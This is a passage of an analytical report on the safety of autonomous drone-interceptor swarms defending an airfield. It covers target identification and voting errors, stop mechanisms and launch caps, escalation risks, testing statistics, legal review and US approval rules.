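Before the final approach, each interceptor should also compare its target's position with the encrypted positions the other interceptors broadcast, and break off if the target is too close to any of them. At 80 m/s, a position half a second old is off by 40 m, so the margin must be at least that large. If an interceptor's beacon fails, this check can't protect it, and it can meet every condition for attack in the commander's order, as the neighbouring unit's drone did. The ground software can still protect it by recording where each radar track began and treating anything launched from the airfield's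 own launch boxes as friendly for as long as the radar has tracked it without a break.

Coordination gets harder as more interceptors crowd around each target. *Shepherd Grid Strategy* (Kriuk and Kriuk, 2025) describes a group of interceptors that chase a drone, follow it, form a moving grid around it and only then strike, with some holding the formation while others attack. That could suit a single evasive intruder. If each grid took four interceptors, the airfield could deal with only five of its 30 attackers at once.

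### Trials with real robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the largest test of one person commanding many robots in OFFSET, a programme for infantry rather than air defence. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes six field experiments of growing difficulty, aimed at giving small infantry units large teams of flying and ground robots. The last took place at Fort Campbell, Tennessee, in November 2021.

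*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The team fielded up to 139 aerial robots, 44 ground robots and 100 simulated ones at a mock town. A commander in a virtual-reality headset ordered tasks such as surveying a building, and a central dispatcher picked robots that were close enough and had the right equipment. During 12 shifts, a program used sensors on the commander's body to estimate workload every five seconds. It classed 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours.

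The headline figure does not reflect all of the job's difficulty. The two commanders had helped build the system and had worked on it for four years. Watching the display was a large part of the job, but the headset had no eye tracker, so the visual part of their workload was estimated with a model rather than measured. The trial is good evidence that a trained person can direct a swarm. Because the robots identified objects by reading printed tags, it provides no evidence that a swarm can tell friends from enemies.

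The airfield can learn more from the dispatcher's failures than from the average. The dispatcher sometimes offered real robots for tasks meant only for simulated ones, and choosing one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander then had to choose robots one by one, and described feeling "red lined". When the mobile network slowed down, positions arrived at least half a minute late, and the commanders kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one of them said. On the last day, a commander ordered five aerial robots to launch and only one did. One of the airfield's interceptors flies 2.4 km in half a minute, so a display that late would be worse than none. The console should show the age of every position and remove those that are too old to act on.

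By 2026 militaries were running smaller trials with more modern swarms. The British government's defence laboratory, Dstl, reports that the army completed eight weeks of experiments with eight drones that operators command as a group. The drones are meant mainly for jobs such as surveillance. Mediafax's *Noul război*, a Romanian news report, describes a defensive swarm closer to the airfield example, which Lockheed Martin demonstrated at an American exercise in September. The swarm forms a three-dimensional barrier and shifts it as the attacking swarm changes course. The company says the formation held when some drones briefly lost their connection. That result is encouraging, but it comes from the manufacturer and doesn't show whether the swarm would hit the right aircraft.

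### Interceptors in combat

The commander of Ukraine's unmanned air defence said that interceptor drones accounted for 30% of the Russian drones destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). The figure leaves out drones that nobody shot down, and it comes from one side in the war.

In spring 2026 each Ukrainian interceptor drone still had its own pilot, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade*, so these were not swarms in the sense used here. Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology organisation, was testing parts of a swarm system and wanted one operator to manage several interceptors, each assigned its own target. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* reports that engineers were still working on how the drones exchange data, and that Brave1 wanted to keep people in the loop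 for "target control".

Thousands of pilots make mostly independent mistakes. One may mistake a friendly drone for a Shahed while another recognises it. If a single program identifies targets for all of them, it will make the same errors everywhere, and Ukraine's record with piloted interceptors doesn't show how often that would happen.

### Three votes and one mistake

One safeguard is to have several robots judge an object and require a majority before anyone treats it as an attacker. The vote can go to the operator as evidence or serve as a condition in a pre-authorisation. This safeguard helps less if the robots make the same mistakes.

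Suppose three robots vote on whether an aircraft is an attacker, two votes are enough to decide, and each robot mistakes a friendly aircraft for an attacker 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, any given pair is wrong together 0.01% of the time, and with three possible pairs, the group misidentifies a friendly aircraft about 0.03% of the time. If the robots always err together, the rate stays at 1%.

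Real robots fall somewhere in between. A common-cause error is one fault that makes several machines fail in the same way at the same time. If a certain share of each robot's errors has a common cause, then approximately:

**chance of a wrong majority = shared × p + 3 × ((1 − shared) × p)²**

Here p is one robot's error rate. The first term covers errors that affect all three robots at once, and the second covers separate errors that happen to coincide.

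| Errors in common | Wrong majority | Wrong verdicts in 10,000 friendly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 3 |
| A tenth | 0.12% | 12 |
| All | 1% | 100 |

If the robots share a tenth of their errors, the risk is four times as high as if they shared none, and the shared errors account for about 80% of it. Adding voters barely helps, because extra votes can't remove the shared errors. Using five robots with a majority of three lowers the risk from 0.12% to 0.10%. Keeping the original three robots and halving the shared portion to a twentieth of their errors lowers it to about 0.08%.

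A supplier needs a lot of data to prove a claim of independence. For 1,000 recorded friendly tracks, the expected numbers of wrong majorities from the top two rows of the table are 0.3 and 1.2, which are too close to tell apart. For 10,000 tracks, they are 3 and 12. The recordings must also include conditions likely to fool every system at once, such as low sun behind a friendly drone with a new paint scheme.

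Three interceptors of the same model share nearly every source of error. They have the same camera and software trained on the same pictures, and they all received last week's update on the same night. The radar may also have labeled the object before directing them to it. Each robot should therefore record its own classification before it receives any other. The Patriot posts that confirmed each other's false missile in 2003 had no such rule. The airfield can also install new software on a third of its interceptors first and compare their classifications with those of the rest.

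The stronger remedy is to mix sensors and software, but a majority vote can cancel the benefit. Suppose two interceptors are identical and a third has an infrared camera and a different supplier's software. The identical pair always agree, so they outvote the third even when they are wrong and it is right. The risk is still 1%, the same as for one robot. To reduce it, the rule has to require agreement between different kinds of robot. If one of each kind must agree and their errors are independent, the risk falls to 0.01%. Even if the second kind has an error rate of 5%, the joint risk is only 0.05%.

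Requiring both programs to agree that a drone is hostile also misses more attackers, as requiring any second sign of hostility does. If each program recognises 95% of attackers, both recognise about 27 of the 30, or 24 if the second program recognises only 85%. That is still more than 20 interceptors can stop, but in a raid of ten drones, requiring agreement between two programs that each recognise 95% lets about one through.

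Getting a second verdict also takes time. Waiting 5 s for the infrared picture leaves the operator time for only six of the seven reviews, and using the interceptors themselves to cross-check each object takes much longer. If three have to look at each object, twenty interceptors can examine only six objects at a time, and at 10 s a look they need 50 s for all 30 drones, not counting the flights between them. Fixed cameras on the ground are better for cross-checking in a large raid, with the interceptor's own camera as a last check.

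Equipment from different makers also has to work together, but Bell (2022) warns in *Countering Swarms* that counter-drone products from different companies often cannot, which leaves the operator without one combined, timely picture. SAPIENT, an open design from Dstl and the British agency Innovate UK, lets sensors and decision software from different makers exchange information. *NATO trials Dstl standard for counter-drone systems* reports more than 70 connections between systems at one exercise. According to *Security breach averted*, Dutch forces used equipment built to this standard to stop unauthorised drones around the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. A shared standard makes it practical to mix equipment, but every system then depends on the software that translates between makers. If that software converts a height wrongly, every sensor's report is wrong in the same way.

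The operator can recover most of the attackers that the stricter rule loses. If two independent kinds each recognise 95% of attackers, they will disagree about roughly three of the 30 drones, which is well within the operator's limit of six reviews. Both will miss the same attacker only about once in 13 raids. When detection comes too late for any review, the commander's order should treat a split vote as a reason to hold fire if anyone friendly might be flying.

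## Stopping the loop when it is wrong

Comparing independent sensors catches some wrong labels before launch, but not all of them. When one gets through, the airfield's system may go on sending interceptors after friendly aircraft until someone stops it. The stop delay is the time from the first wrong engagement until an order to stop takes effect, and it largely determines how many interceptors leave by mistake:

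**wrong launches = launch rate × stop delay**

Suppose the launch boxes release one interceptor every 2 s (the airfield's numbers are illustrative throughout). The operator takes 10 s to notice that something is wrong and 6 s to decide to stop the defence. The order takes 1 s to reach the boxes and 3 s to take effect, because a launch sequence may already be running. The total stop delay is therefore 20 s, and ten interceptors leave before the order takes effect.

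Halving the transmission time would save half a second, less than the time between launches. Halving the time to notice would save two or three launches, so a clearer display would help more than a faster radio. Deciding can take the longest. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that it took almost five minutes in the Gettysburg shootdown, although a lawyer on the carrier group's staff had seen friendly markings on a supposed enemy missile in the minute the firing began. At one launch every 2 s, the airfield would have emptied all twenty boxes in the first 38 s.

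The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for suspected friendly fire. The airfield could go further and let anyone on watch lock the boxes by saying such a word, and discuss the decision afterwards. The Department of Defense requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour, but that principle doesn't specify how quickly. A specification should set a time limit and define when it starts.

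### What a launch cap saves and costs

A cap limits mistaken launches even if nobody notices the error. With a cap of four launches per authorisation, the boxes lock after the fourth interceptor and stay locked until a person renews the authorisation, so four interceptors leave by mistake instead of ten.

In a real raid of 30 drones, the same lock hinders the defenders. The table assumes that launches begin as soon as the tracks form and must end within the 57.5 s window, and that every interceptor hits.

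| Rule (illustrative) | Wrong launches if the error starts with the first shot | Launches in a real raid | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, 2 s apart | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| No cap, 3 s apart | 7 | 20 | 10 |
| Cap of four, never renewed | 4 | 4 | 26 |
| Cap of four, each renewal takes 8 s | 4 | 17 | 13 |
| Cap of four, each renewal takes 6 s | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Cap of four, lifted after the first result | 4 | 13 | 17 |

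If nobody renews permission to launch once the cap is reached, 16 interceptors stay in their boxes while 26 drones arrive. That would help attackers, who already design strikes on air bases "to overwhelm traditional defenses", according to Air University's *No Base Is Safe*. If the operator can renew permission in 6 s, the cap doesn't reduce the number of launches, because twenty launches 2 s apart leave almost 20 s of the window unused.

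Waiting for evidence takes longer. The first interceptor meets its target about 35 s after launch, and the sensors need another 5 s to report the result. If the operator waits for that report before lifting the cap, there is time for nine more launches.

Fast renewals also weaken the cap, because the operator has less time to notice an error before renewing. If the wrong launches begin near the end of one batch of four, the operator may renew before noticing, and five or six interceptors may launch by mistake.

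Spacing the launches 3 s apart instead of 2 s reduces the wrong launches from ten to seven and still leaves time to launch all twenty interceptors, but only if firing starts immediately. If group approval takes 20 s, the remaining 37.5 s is enough for 19 launches at 2 s spacing or 13 at 3 s.

When the radar detects the drones at only 2.5 km, the window is 7.5 s, which is enough time to launch at most four interceptors one at a time. This is when the commander has the strongest reason to allow automatic fire, and the cap of four does not reduce the number of interceptors that can be launched.

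### Stopping an interceptor in flight

Locking the boxes is the most reliable way to stop, since the order can travel by cable, but it does not stop interceptors already in flight. If those can turn back, an order that takes effect after 20 s can still save a distant aircraft. An interceptor flying at 80 m/s and an aircraft approaching it at 50 m/s close 2.6 km in that time, so the order comes too late for a friendly aircraft that is nearer than that when the interceptor launches.

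The wording of the order also matters. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) defines "hold fire" as an order to stop firing and, if technically possible, keep missiles already in flight from hitting. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence but lets those missiles continue, so it is the wrong order for saving a friendly jet. It is usually meant to keep two weapons from attacking the same target. Units under "weapons hold" may still fire in self-defence, as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were doing. The airfield's console should have one button that locks the boxes and recalls everything in the air, with a label that nobody can confuse with any of these orders.

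A missile that can't turn back may be able to destroy itself instead. This scatters debris, and a mistaken order wastes the missile. In June 2017 an American SM-3 interceptor missed its target in a test because a sailor had marked the incoming missile as friendly, which made the interceptor self-destruct, according to CSIS (2017). In combat that mistake could have let a real missile through. An enemy who could imitate the self-destruct order would use it to destroy interceptors, so the airfield should encrypt the order and check before each watch that the keys work.

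Anyone on watch should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should require more authority. This is compatible with American doctrine, since the U.S. Air Force allows commanders to delegate fire control orders to the tactical level.

### Letting the system suspend itself

Automatic suspension removes the time people spend noticing and deciding. Suppose the airfield queries the test transponder on its tower every 5 s and locks the boxes if no reply comes. The order takes another 4 s to arrive and take effect, so the stop delay is at most 9 s, which allows about five wrong launches instead of ten. The lock could also trigger when two sensors disagree about the same track or when launches outnumber confirmed targets. The Gettysburg's crew did not know that their IFF was failing, but a lock like this would not have depended on their knowing.

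Automatic suspension catches only the faults its designers thought of. It would not have been triggered by the neighbouring unit's drone, which met every condition in the commander's order, because all the equipment was working.

A false warning does little harm if the operator has time to clear it. If the operator takes 20 s to check and unlock the boxes, the airfield still launches 19 out of 20 interceptors. But with detection at 2.5 km, a 20 s suspension ends the defence. Because an attacker can jam IFF on purpose, the lock should still allow individual approval when there is time.

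### When the radio link fails

Recalling an interceptor requires a working radio link, and an attacker may be jamming it. Engineers can instead design the interceptor to attack only while it keeps receiving permission. Jamming then can't prevent operators from stopping the interceptor, but it lets the attacker stop it at any time.

Suppose the link fails with all twenty interceptors in the air. If they turn back, all 30 drones get through instead of ten. If they carry on and one of them is chasing a helicopter, nobody on the ground can call it off. Human Rights Watch notes that the Department of Defense's directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure.

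American rules do not settle the choice. Under the U.S. Army manual, a unit that loses voice, data and chat links with its headquarters makes its own decisions under the latest published rules. That works better for a trained crew, who can still look up and see an airliner, than for an interceptor. Under the Department of Defense's stricter 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost contact could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. The matching paragraph of the 2023 version leaves this rule out.

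The 2023 directive keeps the rule that a weapon must break off or seek input from its operator when it cannot stay within its limits. Scharre (2023) points out that those limits now include area as well as time. But an interceptor that has lost the link to its operator can keep attacking without breaking this rule if it still knows where it is.

There is a serious case for letting a weapon keep operating after it loses contact. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, autonomous weapons are becoming critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. An enemy with a jammer could easily defeat a force that stops whenever it loses contact. The commentary places human judgement before launch, so the person who made that judgement cannot act on anything learned afterwards.

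For the airfield, the abandoned 2012 rule still looks like the best default. An interceptor that loses contact should finish the attack on its approved target, within its limits, and then return. If one in five misses, four interceptors return that might have tried again, which is tolerable. When a crewed friendly aircraft is in the air, the commander should instead set the interceptors before launch to break off if the link fails. Jamming can then let the whole raid through, which strengthens the case for sending friendly aircraft to a waiting area first.

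### How a flash war might start

Stopping the loop is harder when the other side's machines are reacting too. Scharre compares the danger to that in stock trading, where programs act within milliseconds and people cannot intervene. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked whether there could be "something like a flash war", in which the two sides' systems interact so fast that people struggle to control the escalation.

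A single mistake can escalate even if every system then works as designed. Suppose two neighbouring forces have twenty weapons each, and each force's software answers every shot with two of its own 5 s later. One side fires once by accident. The first three replies are 2, 4 and 8 shots. The fourth would be 16, but the side that fired first has only 15 weapons left and fires them all, 20 s after the accident. A commander whose stop order took 20 s to take effect would have stopped almost nothing.

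If the software instead fired one shot for every two it received, a mistaken salvo of eight would bring replies of four, two and one, and the exchange would end by itself. The size of the replies determines whether the exchange grows. Slower machines following the first rule would still escalate, but someone might have time to interrupt them by telephone.

The argument has little direct evidence. No flash war appears to have happened, and a single wargame in which machine-speed decisions led to faster escalation is weak evidence. Scharre's best evidence comes from finance.

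### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law puts the temporary losses at about $1 trillion. Much of the selling began in the E-mini, a Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) contract on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to the New York Times account quoted by Drum (2010), regulators found that one firm had tried to hedge its position abruptly, and they found no manipulation.

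That firm's program sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, first bought the contracts and then began reselling them. Their trading raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. Because there were too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders then traded contracts back and forth among themselves for about a minute and a half. Each program followed its own rules, and together they drove the price down.

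At 2:45:28 pm, CME's automatic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed no trades (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause came at the day's low, and slides from the SEC (2010), the American stock market regulator, show prices rebounding from that point. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The pause probably helped, given its timing, but one event can't prove that prices would have kept falling without it.

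A circuit breaker of this kind interrupts the programs' reactions to each other and gives other participants time to act, but it doesn't repair the program that caused the trouble. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the original program kept selling until 2.51 pm, when the market was already rising. The recovery depended on buyers who saw a bargain. The airfield has no equivalent of those buyers, and a friendly aircraft labelled hostile will still be labelled hostile five seconds later. The airfield's breaker should therefore stay open until someone has checked what went wrong, rather than reset on a timer.

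FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators said the five-second trading pause had worked well but could prove too short if major news was moving the market. Pausing a defensive weapon during an air attack also gives the attackers time to get closer. Drones at 50 m/s fly another 250 m in five seconds.

### Where the comparison fails

CME could halt buyers and sellers together because all their E-mini orders went through its computers. Hostile forces share no such system. Scharre observes in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the fail-safes that regulators built into stock markets. A commander who pauses their own side's weapons leaves the enemy's firing, and can only hope that the enemy's software holds back in response.

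Stopping an autonomous weapon does not undo the damage it has already done. In the 2010 flash crash, the price of E-mini futures recovered within minutes, and exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices. But nobody can restore a destroyed aircraft or its crew, and the loss gives the other side a reason to keep fighting after the machines have stopped.

The closest military equivalent is a launch cap, because one side can adopt it alone. In the exchange between two forces with twenty weapons each, suppose only the side that fired by accident has a cap of four. It fires one shot, receives two, and answers with the three it has left under the cap. The other side replies with six and then stops because it receives no more fire, so the exchange ends at 12 shots. This works against software that only reacts. Against an enemy who has decided to attack, the cap prevents the side that adopted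 it from firing its remaining weapons, and that side may be unable to tell in the first 20 s which opponent it faces.

### Does local defence escalate less?

Advocates can argue that none of this applies to systems like the airfield's. The interceptors fly over the defender's own ground and destroy incoming drones, but they don't strike the people who launched the drones. In the two-force example, the defence would send back no shots, so the other side would have nothing new to answer and the exchange could not grow.

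For a fixed site that fires only at unmanned aircraft close by, this is largely right. An attacker who loses 20 drones over the airfield has lost expendable equipment. The claim is weaker if the system shoots down something else. After Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, the United States thanked the Kuwaiti forces for their efforts, according to a statement reproduced in Ada Derana's *Three US fighter jets went down in Kuwait due to friendly fire* (2026). The shots were defensive and the mistake caused no fighting between the two countries, but they were allies on speaking terms and all six crew members had survived. A rival that lost three crewed jets near its border would probably be less forgiving.

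The area covered by "local" defense can also move. The Department of Defense's exemption from senior review extends to supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on deployment, and an uncrewed patrol boat carries its defended area with it. If two rival boats are each set to fire on any unmanned craft that comes within 2 km, they can meet in open water and each classify the other as the attacker. Both would be acting in local defense, and either would gain an advantage by firing first. Defenses at two airfields 50 km apart can't trigger each other this way because the airfields don't move.

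The reply also depends on what else receives the airfield's data. A radar that tracks an attacking drone may be able to estimate its launch point, and a commander may want to pass that position to artillery. If the artillery then fires automatically, the defence is no longer local, even though every interceptor stays inside its boundary. The specification should forbid the system from triggering any weapon outside its own launch boxes, and require a person to decide on any strike against the drone's launch point.

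## Testing the loop and approving its use

Before anyone switches the airfield's system on, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough. The error they most want to rule out, an interceptor sent after a friendly aircraft, may be too rare to show up in any test they could practically run.

Suppose the supplier flies 100 friendly aircraft past the system and it labels none of them hostile. A system that mislabels 3% of friendly aircraft would still pass that test about one time in 20. The general rule for a test without failures is:

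**highest failure rate still plausible ≈ 3 / number of clean trials**

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. It falls to 5% when np is about 3, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when all n trials succeed. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show it.

Showing that the error rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 independent trials without an error. At that rate, 41,000 encounters, as many as the coalition's flights over Iraq in 2003, would still produce about four errors. An airfield with 20 friendly flights a day, again an illustrative figure, would need more than four years to collect 30,000 trials. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000. If the supplier fixes the fault and keeps counting, the total will include trials of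 a different system.

Simple limits can reduce the number of trials needed for the proof. Suppose the classifier and the 4 m wingspan limit each pass 300 trials without an error, which puts an upper bound of 1% on each one's error rate. If they fail independently, both will be wrong about the same aircraft at most about once in 10,000 times, and the supplier will have shown this with 600 trials instead of 30,000. But a radar that points the camera at the wrong object could make both checks fail at once, so the supplier also has to test for shared faults.

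### Why simulated trials count for less

A computer can run 30,000 trials overnight. Suppose it builds them from 300 recorded flights, each replayed 100 times with slightly different wind and sensor noise. If the software mislabels an aircraft because of its shape, it will probably mislabel most of the copies too. In the worst case the 30,000 trials are worth only 300, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. For copies that are less alike, survey statisticians have a rule of thumb:

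**effective trials = trials / (1 + (copies of each flight − 1) × correlation)**

With 100 copies and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 trials provide about as much information as 2,750 independent trials, which gives a bound of about one in 900. This figure is rough because the formula works better for averages than for very rare errors.

Simulated flights also contain only the faults that programmers thought to include. The Gettysburg's IFF sometimes showed old replies, a fault that would never have appeared in a simulation where IFF either works or doesn't.

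Even a realistic mix of flights contains few dangerous cases. If one friendly flight in 1,000 has a dead transponder, 30,000 random flights include about 30 such cases. If the system handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 10% for these aircraft, which are the most at risk. Handling 3,000 such flights without a failure would lower that limit to 0.1%. Testers should therefore run far more of the difficult cases than normal traffic contains, then weight the results by how often each case occurs. They can't do this for problems nobody has thought of, so the later tests need real aircraft and equipment.

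### A test sequence

The stages below run from cheapest to most expensive, so that most faults turn up before flight tests. Before testing starts, whoever approves the system should sign off on which results would block approval, because people find it hard to agree on a standard once they know the system has missed it.

| Stage | Measure | Failure it can reveal | Result that blocks approval (illustrative) |
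|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Wrong labels by aircraft type and weather | Poor recognition of unfamiliar aircraft | Any crewed type mislabelled more than once in 1,000 tracks |
| Simulation | Wrong launches and attackers stopped in 10,000 raids | Swapped labels, wasted interceptors, limits that don't hold | One launch outside the commander's limits |
| Hardware with friendly and civilian traffic | Each aircraft's label from detection to landing | Faulty antennas, late position reports, badly set clocks | One crewed aircraft that meets every condition for firing |
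| Degraded sensors | Time from each fault to a warning on the console | Faults that nobody notices | No warning within 10 s |
| Full raid with the real crew | Wrong shots refused, attackers stopped, stop delay | Overload and automation bias | A stop delay over 20 s, or one approved shot at a crewed aircraft |
| Live use with firing disabled | Shots the system would have fired | Local conditions missing from earlier stages | One such shot at a crewed aircraft |

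Every stage also needs a limit on the share of attackers the system misses, such as 5%. Without that limit, a system that never fires would pass most of the stages.

The recordings should come from days, and preferably places, that the supplier did not use to train the software. Testers should break down the results by aircraft type, since a program can be right 99.9% of the time and still mislabel every gyrocopter. They should then compare the simulation with a few dozen real flights. If the simulated radar detects drones at 5 km and the real one detects them at only 3 km in drizzle, the simulated raids are too easy.

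In the hardware stage, the crew lock the launch boxes and fly the airfield's own helicopter and drones past the sensors while normal civilian traffic passes overhead. Shots at target drones need a separate firing range, and they also provide limited evidence. If 18 of 20 interceptors hit, the test rules out only hit rates below about 72%. At 72%, the airfield's 20 interceptors would stop about 14 of the 30 drones, and at 90% they would stop 18.

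In the degraded stage, testers disconnect the IFF antenna, delay position reports by 10 s or jam satellite navigation, without telling the crew. They should also test pairs of faults, because the Gettysburg had several at once.

The crew in the full raid must be the people who will do the job, with the training they will have in service. The raid should include friendly aircraft that the software labels wrongly, to test whether the crew can catch a mistake. Any request to release the software must also address bad test results, which the request after the Army's 2006 Patriot test barely did.

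The last stage runs the whole system on everyday traffic with the boxes locked so that nothing can launch. About 1,800 friendly flights pass in 90 days, and if the system makes no errors on them, the airfield can put an upper bound of one in 600 on its error rate for friendly flights. Real attackers will probably be scarce, so the airfield has to fly mock ones. Because operators know that nothing can launch, this stage tests the equipment better than it tests their judgement.

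Ninety days is a long time for an airfield under threat, but the airfield can start with individual approval once the crew have passed the raid test. It can keep automatic firing disabled while the system collects evidence in the background.

### Two error rates from one setting

Recognition software gives each track a score, and a threshold determines which scores count as hostile. Suppose a low threshold misses 1% of attackers and flags ten in 10,000 friendly flights as hostile, while a high one misses 10% and flags one. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise "as few as 1% missed" and "as few as one false alarm in 10,000 flights", although no threshold achieves both. Testers should fix the threshold before the test and report missed attacks and wrongful engagements from the same run.

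In a year at the airfield, with 7,300 friendly flights and one raid of 30 drones, the low threshold produces about seven false alarms and misses an average of 0.3 drones. The high threshold produces fewer than one false alarm but misses three drones. If the operator approves every shot, handling the seven false alarms takes about a minute a year, and the low threshold is clearly better. If the system fires by itself, those false alarms could lead to seven shots at friendly aircraft. Each firing mode may therefore need its own threshold and its own test.

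The US Department of Defense also accepts some risk so that the weapon can do its job. It wants unintended engagements reduced to "acceptable levels", and its directive explicitly rejects minimising risk by never engaging targets. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", so the airfield's commander has to set one.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own review. The article doesn't specify a method or test, and states don't have to publish the result.

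Legal reviewers typically ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can aim it at a specific military target. These questions are easy to answer for a piloted interceptor with a small warhead. When software chooses the target, a lawyer needs test results to answer the third question, and the answer may depend on where the weapon is used. Such an interceptor could be lawful over a closed airfield at night but indiscriminate beside a busy flying club. A useful review states the air traffic, sensors and firing modes for which its conclusion holds.

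The review should also cover the software on the ground. CSIS argues that software should count as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. At the airfield, that software affects who gets hit more than the interceptor does, so a review of only the drone and its warhead would miss most of the risk.

The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Department of Defense's directive requires much the same. Lawyers must review every purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. They assess the weapon in its intended use but can't foresee every order a commander will write, so the airfield's legal adviser should read the pre-authorisations too.

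### Who has to approve it in the United States

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of all these weapons, regardless of how the military buys them or whether the Pentagon's central test office oversees the programme. Testers must consider enemies who adapt and look for behaviour nobody designed. If the system uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

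Some weapons then also need senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development. A second approval is needed before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. At this stage the three officials must verify, among other things, that operators can understand the displays, that training has prepared them to exercise judgement and that someone is monitoring for changes that could cause failures. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

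Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, as are supervised systems for local defence or for protecting deployed uncrewed vehicles. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt, and these could include some jammers.

The airfield's veto mode would qualify for the local defence exemption if the supervisor has time to intervene, but the directive still requires officials to document why a system qualifies, before formal development and again before fielding. A commander who later left the console unattended would be outside the exemption and would need specific approval.

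A new weapon designed like Patriot would probably skip senior review, even though Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Supporters of the exemption can reply that these systems protect people against attacks that leave little time, and that testing and legal review still apply. The three senior officials might not have spotted Patriot's overly broad criteria for identifying missiles. The exemption is easier to accept if the tests are good, so it becomes more important to have enough testers and to keep them independent.

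### Testers and approvals in late 2026

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, has lost most of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By September 2025 it had recovered to 45. The article draws on an audit that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, published in June 2026.

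DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some programmes had finished testing or been cancelled. The office also closed its directorate for net-centric, space and missile defence systems, and staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Both gaps matter when testing a defence that enemies will try to jam.

A counter-drone system may never have reached the list anyway. DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in the Pentagon's faster "middle tier" of acquisition. GAO (2026) reports that DOT&E staff feared the services might use this route to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO said the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It identified a risk but did not confirm any case in which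 troops had received a weapon with an undetected fault.

Outsiders now have less test evidence to check. The Pentagon has removed 25 years of DOT&E's annual reports from public view, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, which cites Responsible Statecraft. Officials argue that enemies could use AI to piece together American weaknesses from unclassified details. That is a real concern, though critics say some direct links to the reports still work. The main public findings on the vehicle defence system Trophy came from such reports, and published results for individual counter-drone systems are already scarce. An airfield buying a system should write access to the full test data into the contract.

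"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025, according to Military Times. Fielding a weapon quickly does protect people if the alternative is an undefended base, as Port Shuaiba may have been. But if testers miss a recognition fault before purchase, operators find it later, possibly with friendly aircraft overhead.

His counter-drone memorandum of 28 September 2026 applies this approach to systems like the airfield's. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk. The corrected version from November has officials record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" and report them to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work, Vincent writes. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's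 Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a rejection also needs a signed explanation, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, so the memo doesn't ignore wrongful engagements.

A reviewer at the airfield can work with these rules. If the results that would block approval were agreed in advance, a failed stage already provides the signed explanation. The 10-day target for legal reviews starts when the lawyers receive the necessary information, which should include the test results. The memo also allows interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, which suits an airfield that begins with individual approval.

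The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change creates a new risk", according to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The task force will keep shared hazard assessments, which should spare small bases a lot of work. But an assessment from a desert base is of little use for a valley with a flying club and flocks of geese. The airfield should argue that such surroundings are a material change, and test at least the parts that depend on them.

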